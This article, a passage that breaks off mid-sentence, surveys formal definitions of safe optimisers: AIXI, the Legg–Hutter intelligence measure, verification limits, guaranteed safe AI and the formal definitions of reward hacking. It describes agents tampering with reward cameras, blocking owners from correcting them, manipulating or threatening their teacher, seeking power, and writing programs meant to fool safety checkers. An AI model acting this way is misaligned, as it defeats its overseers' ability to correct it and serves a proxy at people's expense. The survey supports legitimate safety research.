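# Formal definitions of powerful optimisers that pursue goals only as intended

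## What is a powerful optimiser, and what would it mean for it to pursue a goal only as intended?

An optimiser is a system that selects actions by how well it expects them to score on some objective. The objective its designers write down usually captures only part of what they want. A capable optimiser may then score well in ways they never wanted, such as by interfering with the device that measures the score. A small branch of AI safety research tries to define mathematically a very capable optimiser that does not do this.

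A robot might be given the job of keeping a floor clean. A camera on a stand points at the floor, and the robot receives a reward whenever the picture shows a clean floor. The robot can earn reward by cleaning, by covering the camera with a photograph of a clean floor, or by stopping anyone from moving the camera. Its owners want it only to clean.

### The agent and its environment

The standard mathematical setting comes from reinforcement learning, the part of AI that trains systems with rewards. Legg and Hutter adopted it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) because they needed a way to give a machine a goal without assuming it understands language, much as a trainer rewards a dog with food.

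An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy π gives the probability of each action after each history. The environment μ gives the probability of each observation and reward after each history. Everything outside the agent belongs to μ, so for the robot μ includes the dirt, the camera, the cable and the owners.

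To compare policies, one has to decide how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that earns 0.9 in every step and another that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 for good. After 100 steps the first has about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 steps the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks each reward according to how far off it is. The value of policy π in environment μ is then

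$$V_\mu^\pi = \frac{\mathbf{E}\left[\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots\right]}{\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\cdots}$$

where $r_1$ is the reward at step 1 and so on, **E** is the average over everything that might happen, and the division keeps the value between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its size and one a hundred steps away for about 0.6%.

This setting places the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls this "decoupled" agency and extends the theory to agents that model themselves as part of their universe. The simplification matters for safety because real robots are physical objects that people can switch off or reprogram.

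### Making "powerful" precise

A chess computer gets a high value in one environment and is useless in most others. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure general ability, which they describe informally as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", so they average over environments. They include every environment that a computer program can describe. Because there are infinitely many, the weights can't all be equal, so they give simpler environments more weight.

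Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed reference machine print x. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long irregular string generally can't be printed by a program much shorter than itself. An environment μ can also be described by a program, so it has a complexity K(μ). Its weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

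This weighting is the universal prior. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) also describes it as the probability that a universal machine's output starts with a given string when the machine's program is generated by fair coin flips. Short programs turn up by chance more often than long ones.

The motivation is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

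Putting the pieces together gives the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

In this formula, Legg and Hutter drop the discount factor and allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An agent that acts at random scores low. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue scores very low because it plays only chess, which carries a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation scores higher than both, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

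AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its simplest version, for a lifetime of m steps, in one line. With $e_t$ standing for the observation and reward that arrive together at step t, that line amounts to:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m} R\,W, \qquad R=\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t, \qquad W=\sum_{q\in Q}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

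The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be the true environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length. For a given sequence of actions, observations and rewards, Q is the set of programs that would make the reference machine produce exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions, and W is the sum of their weights. AIXI learns by excluding programs that contradict the history so far. R is the total reward from now to the end. AIXI plans through the alternating sums and maxima, averaging over what the environment might return, assuming the best action at the next step, averaging again, and so on to step m. It then takes $a_k$, the first action in the best plan.

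AIXI considers every computable world consistent with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build it, because no program can do this calculation exactly, but researchers study it as an ideal to help them reason about real designs.

This may not pin down "powerful" firmly, because AIXI's behaviour can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. Switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no similar guarantee. They take any computable policy and construct a universal prior dominated by the hypothesis that deviating from the policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI with that prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and since it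 never deviates, it never collects evidence against the hypothesis. The policy could even be to stand in a corner, if that yields a little reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective", since with a suitable prior AIXI scores close to the minimum and an arbitrary computable policy close to the maximum. So the Legg–Hutter measure makes "powerful" precise only once someone has chosen a sensible reference machine, and no theorem identifies the sensible ones.

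### What counts as an optimiser

AIXI is an optimiser because its formula includes a search for the best action. For other systems there is no agreed test, and the research group Dovetail counts finding one among its core problems. Its *Defining optimization* states that no formal definition has gained acceptance and that people tend to feel they know an optimising system when they see one.

Some definitions are based only on behaviour. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* measures optimisation by how small a target the system hits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* restates this as the negative logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If a system reaches the second best of eight outcomes, that fraction is two eighths, or a quarter, which gives two bits of optimisation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista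 et al., 2026) defines an optimiser by how it changes the probabilities of outcomes as its power k grows. At k = 0 it leaves them unchanged. More power never lowers the expected score on the target function, and as k goes to infinity almost all the probability moves to outcomes that score close to the maximum.

Another behavioural idea is that a system optimises a quantity if the quantity would be much lower without the system. Filan gives two counterexamples in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. A screw cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would, yet it is only a rigid object. Filan's bank balance would be much lower without his liver, because he would be dead, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

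Filan later noticed, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, that the test also fails in the other direction. Suppose a second cleaning robot stands by to take over whenever the first stops. Removing the first robot would leave the floor just as clean, even though that robot is optimising.

Filan concluded that a definition should refer to a system's internal workings, so that an engineer could inspect a program before running it. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) propose such a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The bottle cap is not an optimiser by this definition, because it runs no search. But it is hard to say what would count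 as an explicit representation inside a large neural network, and Filan later wrote that he knew of no definition that would let people tell by inspection whether a system is an optimiser.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their example is a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese. Its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and the same movements fit all three. Researchers who look inside the system still have to specify which goals to look for. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further, arguing that every system with inputs and outputs behaves as if it had some goal, so somebody must choose an extra standard for deciding which systems have one in a meaningful sense.

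A camera robot that seeks clean floors and one that seeks clean pictures may do exactly the same things as long as nobody leaves a photograph lying around. *Discovering Agents* (2022) suggests separating such cases by asking how the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. If the robot learned that the camera now plays a recording of a clean floor, a picture-seeker would have no more reason to clean, while a floor-seeker would carry on. This test requires changing the world or having a good causal model of it, because watching alone is not enough to tell the two apart. The problem is most serious for trained systems, which may acquire goals that nobody wrote down. Designs descended from AIXI largely avoid it because their definitions specify both the objective and the search.

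### The stated and the intended objective

The stated objective is the reward or utility function that designers supply, and the intended objective is what they want. The two often differ outside AI as well. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* points out that people care about education but measure test scores, or care about welfare but measure GDP. In AI safety, the problem of getting a machine to work towards the right goals is called value specification, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) found versions of it in several research agendas.

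The formulas above contain only the stated objective. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that in their setting the agent's goal is always to maximise reward, and that any richer goal is implicit in whatever part of the environment generates the reward (for the robot, a camera).

Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that cleaning keeps the floor clean, and the reward at 1, in four steps out of five on average. Covering the camera takes one step without reward, and from then on the photograph earns 1 in every step while the floor stays dirty. After ten steps somebody notices and moves the camera to a clear view, and the robot has to go back to cleaning, unless it has blocked the way to the camera. With γ = 0.95 the values are:

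| Plan | Value on the stated objective (clean picture) | Value on the intended objective (clean floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cover the camera | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Cover the camera and stop anyone from moving it | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The ranking in the middle column is the reverse of the one on the right. The robot in the bottom row is working correctly, since it takes the action with the highest value under the formula, but a weaker planner that never thought of the photograph would have served its owners better. Hutter saw this possibility early. He imagined AIXI controlling a humanoid robot, and his list of behaviours to investigate included manipulating or threatening the teacher to get more reward. Everitt and colleagues conclude more generally that when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one with much higher Legg–Hutter intelligence will typically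 win.

Replacing rewards with a utility function helps to some extent, but someone still has to state the objective. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it, and they generalise AIXI to maximise a utility function over whole histories. A history records the robot's actions as well as its camera pictures, so the function could assign low utility to every history in which the robot fetches a photograph. But whoever writes the function has to think of the photograph in advance.

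Cross and colleagues write f for what humans value and g for what the machine maximises. In their example, a machine controls the switches at a railway junction that two trains are approaching. Humans give 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the outcomes in which one train turns, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The machine's g agrees on the first three outcomes but gives the crash 1.0. One optimiser that Cross and colleagues describe multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by $e^{kg}$ and rescales. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the crash has a probability of 0.25 at k = 0, 0.31 at k = 1, 0.70 at k = 10 and 0.99 at k = 50. Average human value falls from 0.50 at k = 0 to less than 0.01 at k = 50.

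They also prove a general result for finite worlds in which humans rate no state as perfect and do not rate all states the same. If a test of the machine's values allows disagreement on even one state, some g will pass it and still drive human value to its minimum under enough optimisation. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce such a g.

A theorem can use f for the intended objective and make a claim about every possible f without anyone knowing which one is right, but a program needs a particular function to compute with. This is why "as intended" is harder to formalise than anything else here. Histories, programs and probabilities are mathematical objects, while an intention is a fact about the designers. If the designers write their intention down, they have a new stated objective, which again may not match what they meant. Nor is it enough to watch them, since,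 as Cross and colleagues note, earlier work found that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences. In some cases there may be no complete intention to find, because the robot's owners, for example, may never have considered whether it may lock the door against people with muddy shoes.

Any proposed definition must therefore require two things of the machine. It must be competent, meaning that it achieves high value in a wide range of environments, or at least comes close to some reference policy that does. It must also avoid unintended pursuit, meaning that it does not raise its score by means its designers would reject, such as tampering with the camera or seizing resources. AIXI with a sensible prior and the camera's reward is competent, but it would cover the lens. A robot that never moves would leave the camera alone but would not clean the floor.

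## Why prove theorems about machines that cannot be built?

No computer will ever run AIXI, so theorems about it don't describe any machine that will be built. Researchers who study it often use a story about chess to explain why they do.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He correctly argued that a person was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out the steps in Charles Babbage's calculating machine because each follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call the essay "remarkably sophisticated", but Poe was wrong about what machines could do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could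 play perfectly. It would search every possible sequence of legal moves to the end of the game, then work backwards to the move with the best guaranteed result. The search is finite because chess has a rule against games that go on too long without a capture or a pawn move, but it would take far too long on any real computer. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, which required several new ideas, such as skipping branches that cannot affect the choice of move.

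In this kind of work, called unbounded analysis, researchers ask what a program would do with unlimited computing power. The argument for it is that someone who cannot write down a solution even for an infinitely fast computer does not yet understand the problem. Proponents think AI safety is in this position, because there is no agreed design for a machine that would be both very capable and safe, even with unlimited computing power.

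Shannon's search also explains why practical chess programs work. He suggested judging a position by counting the pieces, which gives a quick estimate of what the full search would find. Without the idea of the search, it would be hard to say what the count estimates or when to distrust it. Soares and Fallenstein likewise want an exact statement of the problem an AI is meant to solve and a reason to expect that a practical machine solves it. Researchers can begin work on the exact statement before the practical machine exists.

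The analogy is imperfect because everyone knew what checkmate was before Shannon started, so he only needed a method, whereas there is no equivalent definition of success for a machine that pursues a goal only as intended. Soares and Fallenstein also concede that practice came before theory in many fields, but they claim that some of the theory has to come first when mistakes can kill people.

### Why not just test?

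The usual alternative is to build a system, test it and fix whatever goes wrong. Soares and Fallenstein give an example of what this can miss. Two engineers, Bird and Layzell, had a search algorithm design an electronic oscillator. The algorithm's design used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would have left out radio waves, so tests on a simulated board would not have revealed this.

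Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose research programme starts from AIXI and learning theory, made a related argument in an interview with Petillo. People can measure a trend in today's systems, but without a theory they don't know how far it extends, because behaviour may change abruptly beyond the range they measured, or developers may switch to different algorithms. She added that AI researchers have an advantage over physicists, because algorithms are mathematical objects that people can study before there are any data. That advantage has been hard to use on the systems that matter most since, as Kosoy said, nobody has a good theory of why deep learning works.

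*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) argues that all design and analysis "would be hand-waving" unless someone replaces the informal idea of "future AI" with a well-defined algorithm. AIXI was the first complete proposal for such an algorithm. People who disagree about whether AIXI would seize control of its reward can work through the formula instead of arguing indefinitely about an undefined "AI". Formal analysis has already overturned at least one informal argument for the safety of machines that limit how hard they optimise.

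Two organisations founded in 2026 are taking this approach. AIXI Labs plans to express both dangers and safeguards as variants of AIXI, then adapt the promising safeguards to agents built on language models. It starts from an incomputable agent because it wants a general enough setting. Textbook reinforcement learning often assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, but safety research is mostly about irreversible mistakes, which AIXI's environments allow. AIXI Labs would rather study efficient algorithms with guarantees for these environments, but none exist, and it thinks a theory based directly on efficient algorithms would require replacing deep learning.

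One reader of the announcement argued that real training does not resemble the problem AIXI solves. Another asked what the group would do if it found ways to make such agents more capable, since an AIXI-like agent is indifferent to people by construction. A member of the group granted that this worry is "not entirely unfounded" but answered that engineers usually reach a new capability before theorists explain it.

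The other organisation is the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI). Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. They want to repeat what happened in cryptography. People once invented ciphers and patched them when others broke them. Then researchers defined what it would mean for a cipher to be secure. Under one standard definition, an eavesdropper who sees an encrypted message and knows that it is one of two candidates has no efficient way to guess which one noticeably better than chance. Cryptographers could then prove that anyone able to break a given scheme could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, such as factoring very large numbers.

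RESI's website says these inventions have withstood decades of attack, but recent events complicate that claim. *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. Anthropic and OpenAI then confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses. If a weakness makes one of the supposedly infeasible problems feasible to solve, the security proofs that assume it is infeasible are still valid but no longer protect anyone. Engineers can at least tell which systems to replace, because each proof lists its assumptions.

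The analogy is also weaker because cryptographers can define an attacker (any efficient algorithm) and success (guessing the message) without knowing anything about human values. RESI needs comparably precise definitions of a much vaguer kind of failure.

### What a safety theorem consists of

A theorem of this kind has a definition of the machine and of some desirable property, a list of assumptions, and a conclusion. Cohen and colleagues provide a good specimen. Their agent works in episodes. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and in the others the agent plans using whichever model of the world it currently thinks most probable. It consults the mentor less and less often as it learns. Their theorem about its competence is

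$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\left[V_\mu^{\pi^B}(h_{<i})-V_\mu^{\pi^h}(h_{<i})\right]\ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

where μ is the true environment, $\pi^B$ is the agent's policy, $\pi^h$ is the mentor's, $h_{<i}$ is everything that happened before episode i, and V is the expected reward within the episode. In words, choose any margin, however small. From some episode onwards, the agent's expected reward never falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin.

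The main assumption is that the true environment is among the world models the agent considers, and that the mentor's true policy is among the policies it considers.

Even if everything here is correct, the machine can still fail to do what its owners want, because V counts reward and so measures the stated objective. An agent that persuaded the operator to give high scores for bad work would satisfy the theorem, which is why Cohen and colleagues need a separate result about safety.

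Satisfying this assumption takes a lot of computation. To make sure that the true environment is on the agent's list, Cohen and colleagues suggest including every computable environment, so the agent has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. A shorter list would make the calculation more feasible but would probably leave out the true environment, and then the theorem would not apply. Kosoy counts this assumption among the main defects of AIXI-like models, because an agent in a world more complex than itself cannot hold an exact description of that world.

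The conclusion is also weaker than it looks. It holds only in the long run, with no bound on when, so it allows any finite number of bad episodes at the start. It also compares the two policies from whatever situation the agent has reached. If the agent destroys the laboratory in its third episode, and the mentor could earn no reward from then on either, the inequality still holds.

### Two ways to go wrong on paper

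Some mistakes are easier to make when a program can't be run, because nobody sees it fail. One is to simplify away the hard part of the problem, and a warning sign of this is that the paper was very easy to write. Suppose researchers want to describe an agent that can design a successor and be confident that it will keep the agent's goals. If they assume unlimited computing power, they might let the agent check the successor by simulating it exactly. This works in theory, but an agent can only simulate something smaller than itself, and the interesting successors are at least as capable as the agent that builds them. Researchers can restore the missing difficulty by requiring the agent to approve a successor without predicting its every action.

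The other mistake is to hide the difficulty in an undefined term. AIXI's formula ignores the possibility that the agent might damage its own hardware. A theorist could add a term U for the value of the agent's effects on its hardware, but this would only make the formula look complete unless someone could say how to calculate U. A useful test is whether a programmer could write the program given an infinitely fast computer and nothing else, and an agent that "maximises whatever its designers intend" fails it.

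### Does computability theory rule out proofs of safety?

Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies Rice's theorem to AI. Suppose a judge function marks each output of an AI as acceptable or not, and someone claims to have a verifier that can tell, for any AI, whether all its outputs are acceptable. An adversary can write an AI that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code. The AI produces an unacceptable output if the verifier approves it and only acceptable outputs otherwise, so the verifier is wrong about this AI whichever answer it gives.

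Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. One example program goes through the even numbers above 2 and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. Tests of up to a million steps find nothing wrong with it. Watching will eventually catch any program that opens the safe, but no reliable, checkable set of rules can clear every program that never does. Pérez-Acle also proves that any reliable rulebook n bits long leaves out some harmless program of about the same length. A time limit of T steps makes every question decidable, but a checker that is always right must take nearly T steps on some programs, about as long as running them.

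He then measured how often this matters. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. So the problem comes from programs written to defeat the checker, and the result is only mildly reassuring if a capable AI writes the programs.

People can still prove things about programs they have designed for that purpose. Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI, replied in a comment on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that "we don't need to verify general software". Melo and colleagues agree, since people can build infinitely many safe systems from a finite set of parts proved safe, if they combine them in ways that preserve safety. Pérez-Acle points to a checker already in use, which admits an extension to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove the extension safe. Proof-carrying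 code is another option, in which each program arrives with a proof that a simple checker can confirm. An AI that writes a program to fool such a checker will fail, since the program will have no valid proof. These checkers also reject some harmless programs.

Undecidability does not prevent proofs about AIXI, because they concern a single agent with an explicit definition. Large neural networks, however, were not designed with proofs in mind. Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too big for today's verification tools. If a network does a fixed amount of computation on inputs of L bits, whether it always meets a specification is decidable in principle, because one could try all $2^L$ inputs. For 300 bits, which is less than a line of text, that is about 10⁹⁰ inputs.

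Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding design. The judge function checks each output as the network produces it, and the system replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless dummy. The combined system is then safe by construction, whatever the network does. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge function.

### Can anyone specify the world well enough?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most prominent attempt to do this for powerful AI. It proposes equipping an AI system with three components. A world model describes what each of the system's outputs would cause. A safety specification describes which results are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to. The AI can remain a black box.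 Unlike proofs about AIXI, this proof concerns a particular system in a particular setting, but it has the same structure, and its largest assumption is the world model.

Critics attack that assumption. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols and never about the physical world. NASA's engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This gave them a guarantee against certain bugs, but not against a broken transistor, let alone a failed landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

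Dickson's other main example is DNA. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) imagine that AI for designing biochemicals would synthesise only designs that were provably safe for humans. Dickson notes that one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell, in 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to do its harm. A commenter on his post objected that a machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens would need no such simulation. That is true, but the guarantee is much narrower than safety for humans.

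Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model and a verifier only shift the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

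$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε at one in a million, this gives 99.9% for a thousand steps and 37% for a million. The guarantee therefore weakens only slightly over short periods but becomes nearly worthless over long ones, unless the model is extraordinarily good or people keep checking it. Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be right without being exact. A model that puts the temperature below 50 degrees may be entirely correct, and that may be all the proof needs. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler, more cautious controller when they diverge.

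Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can only be dangerous if it can make complicated plans that reliably work, and that if such plans are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that no person can check. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They propose that the model instead allow for a range of things people might do, and that the AI's actions be safe for all of them. Widening the range makes it harder for any useful action to meet this requirement.

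The specification may be harder still. In the discussion of Dickson's post, another commenter who likes proof-carrying code accepted that a programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. The commenter then asked how anyone would specify that a program connected to the internet never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of ordinary requests. Forbidding the program to affect anything would make it as useless as a cleaning robot that never moves. Harm to people is much harder to define than the failure in this example, which involves only software, where every component is in principle known exactly.

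Experience so far suggests that proofs will arrive first where specifications are easy. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally set out to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees in the physical world and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying gatekeeper. In 2026 it shifted its focus to general verification tools and cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to faster AI progress than it had expected and to dwindling prospects for timely international agreement on gatekeepers, not to a failure of the approach. Still, a security property such as "nobody can log in without the right password" is far easier to specify than the absence of harm.

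### When machines find the proofs

For most of this history, proofs took the most effort. Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work of producing safe software into four jobs: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They wanted AI to do everything except the specification, which people would write with AI's help. Nobody would need to trust the AI, because a small, simple program can check a proof, and even the most intelligent AI cannot prove something false.

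Proving theorems has since become much easier. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, finds this hopeful for safety research. In his view, Claude did superhuman research while remaining trustworthy enough to leave unsupervised for weeks, so similar systems might do the same for safety. His evidence that Claude was trustworthy is thin, since it is largely that nobody reported anything going wrong. A commenter replied that the hope depends on whether a solution exists. If lasting alignment of a superintelligence is far harder than the Riemann hypothesis, or impossible, a machine that proves hard theorems is mostly evidence of how capable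 AI has become.

The Riemann hypothesis was stated precisely without a proof. Nobody has stated as precisely what it means for a machine to pursue goals only as intended, and a proof checker cannot supply that definition. It can confirm that an agent meets a definition, but someone has to judge whether the definition is right. In *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and people will have to examine these with particular care. Soares and Fallenstein anticipated this point in 2014. They thought people might safely ask an advanced AI for better approximations to the laws of probability, because they know what those laws are. Before probability theory existed, people could at best have asked for "good ways to revise how confident you are",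 and they would have struggled to tell whether the answer was good.

Some people accept all this and still doubt that there is time. Kosoy told Petillo that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the early theory began, turned to policy and public outreach because it expected powerful AI to arrive before the theory was ready. RESI answers the question of whether its approach is fast enough with "It has to be", and it plans to use AI throughout its research, to test definitions as well as write proofs. For example, an AI could search for agents that satisfy a proposed definition of safety and cover the camera anyway. Researchers could check each one it found for themselves and confirm that the definition was wrong.

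## What must a definition rule out?

Testing a definition of a safe optimiser requires knowing which behaviours count as failures. Theorists have described four kinds of failure precisely enough to reason about. A machine may raise its score while undermining what its designers want, interfere with the signal that reports the score, gather resources and power in ways that harm other people, or do irreversible damage while it is still learning.

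### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score on the stated objective while doing worse on the intended one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the value of a policy π under the stated reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ for its value under the intended one. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

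$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from π to π′ then improves the score but makes things worse. If the set contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and improving the score never makes things worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward is hackable if one choice of rooms scores higher than another but is worth less to the owner. If the owner values each clean room at 1, a reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A reward of 1 for every room is also unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen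 is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 and is worth 2.5, while cleaning the kitchen scores only 1 but is worth 3.

The unhackable cases depend on the robot making a definite choice about each room. Suppose the reward omits only the kitchen and the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing, it averages 0.1 on both the stated and the intended objective. If it cleans only the kitchen every day, it averages 0 on the stated objective and 1 on the intended one. The robot therefore earns more reward for occasionally cleaning the attic, even though cleaning the kitchen every day better meets the intended objective.

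Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If a pair of reward functions is unhackable over all stochastic policies, then either one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, which makes value a linear function of these frequencies. If policies are plotted by their frequencies, those with equal value under a given reward function lie on a flat sheet, and the sheets for different values are parallel. Unless the two reward functions' sheets are parallel to each other, a small change in the frequencies can raise the value under one function and lower it under the other. The stochastic policies fill a solid region, which leaves room for such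 a change.

Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because each of these sets still contains a solid region. With a finite list of policies, every intended reward function has some other non-trivial reward function that is unhackable, unless all the policies on the list behave alike. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a repaired reward unhackable over a list of only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward.

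So a stated objective that ranks policies even slightly wrongly is unsafe under some possible course of optimisation. This doesn't make hacking likely, because the definition counts every disagreement, however small or harmless. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a robot learning to wash dishes might score badly because it solves climate change instead, and nobody needs to worry about that. They also assume that rewards depend only on the current state and action, a narrower setting than AIXI's.

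Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a more forgiving definition. Designers usually imagine ordinary behaviour and choose a reward that correlates with what they want in those cases. The definition represents ordinary behaviour by a trusted policy, which is a reference policy assumed safe, such as normal human driving. The stated reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the intended reward over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the intended reward than the trusted policy.

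One of their tests is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The intended objective is a short total commute and the stated one is high average speed, and the two go together as long as everyone drives normally. A policy optimised for speed makes the self-driving cars block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flows freely, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Another test uses a robot that should water tomatoes but also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. In every environment the correlation held under the trusted policy and broke down under optimisation. Three of them had these scores on the intended objective:

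| Environment | Trusted policy | Policy optimised for the stated reward | Policy optimised for the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The definition also yields a guarantee. Let G be the gain in stated value over the trusted policy and G* the gain in intended value, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the trusted policy. Then

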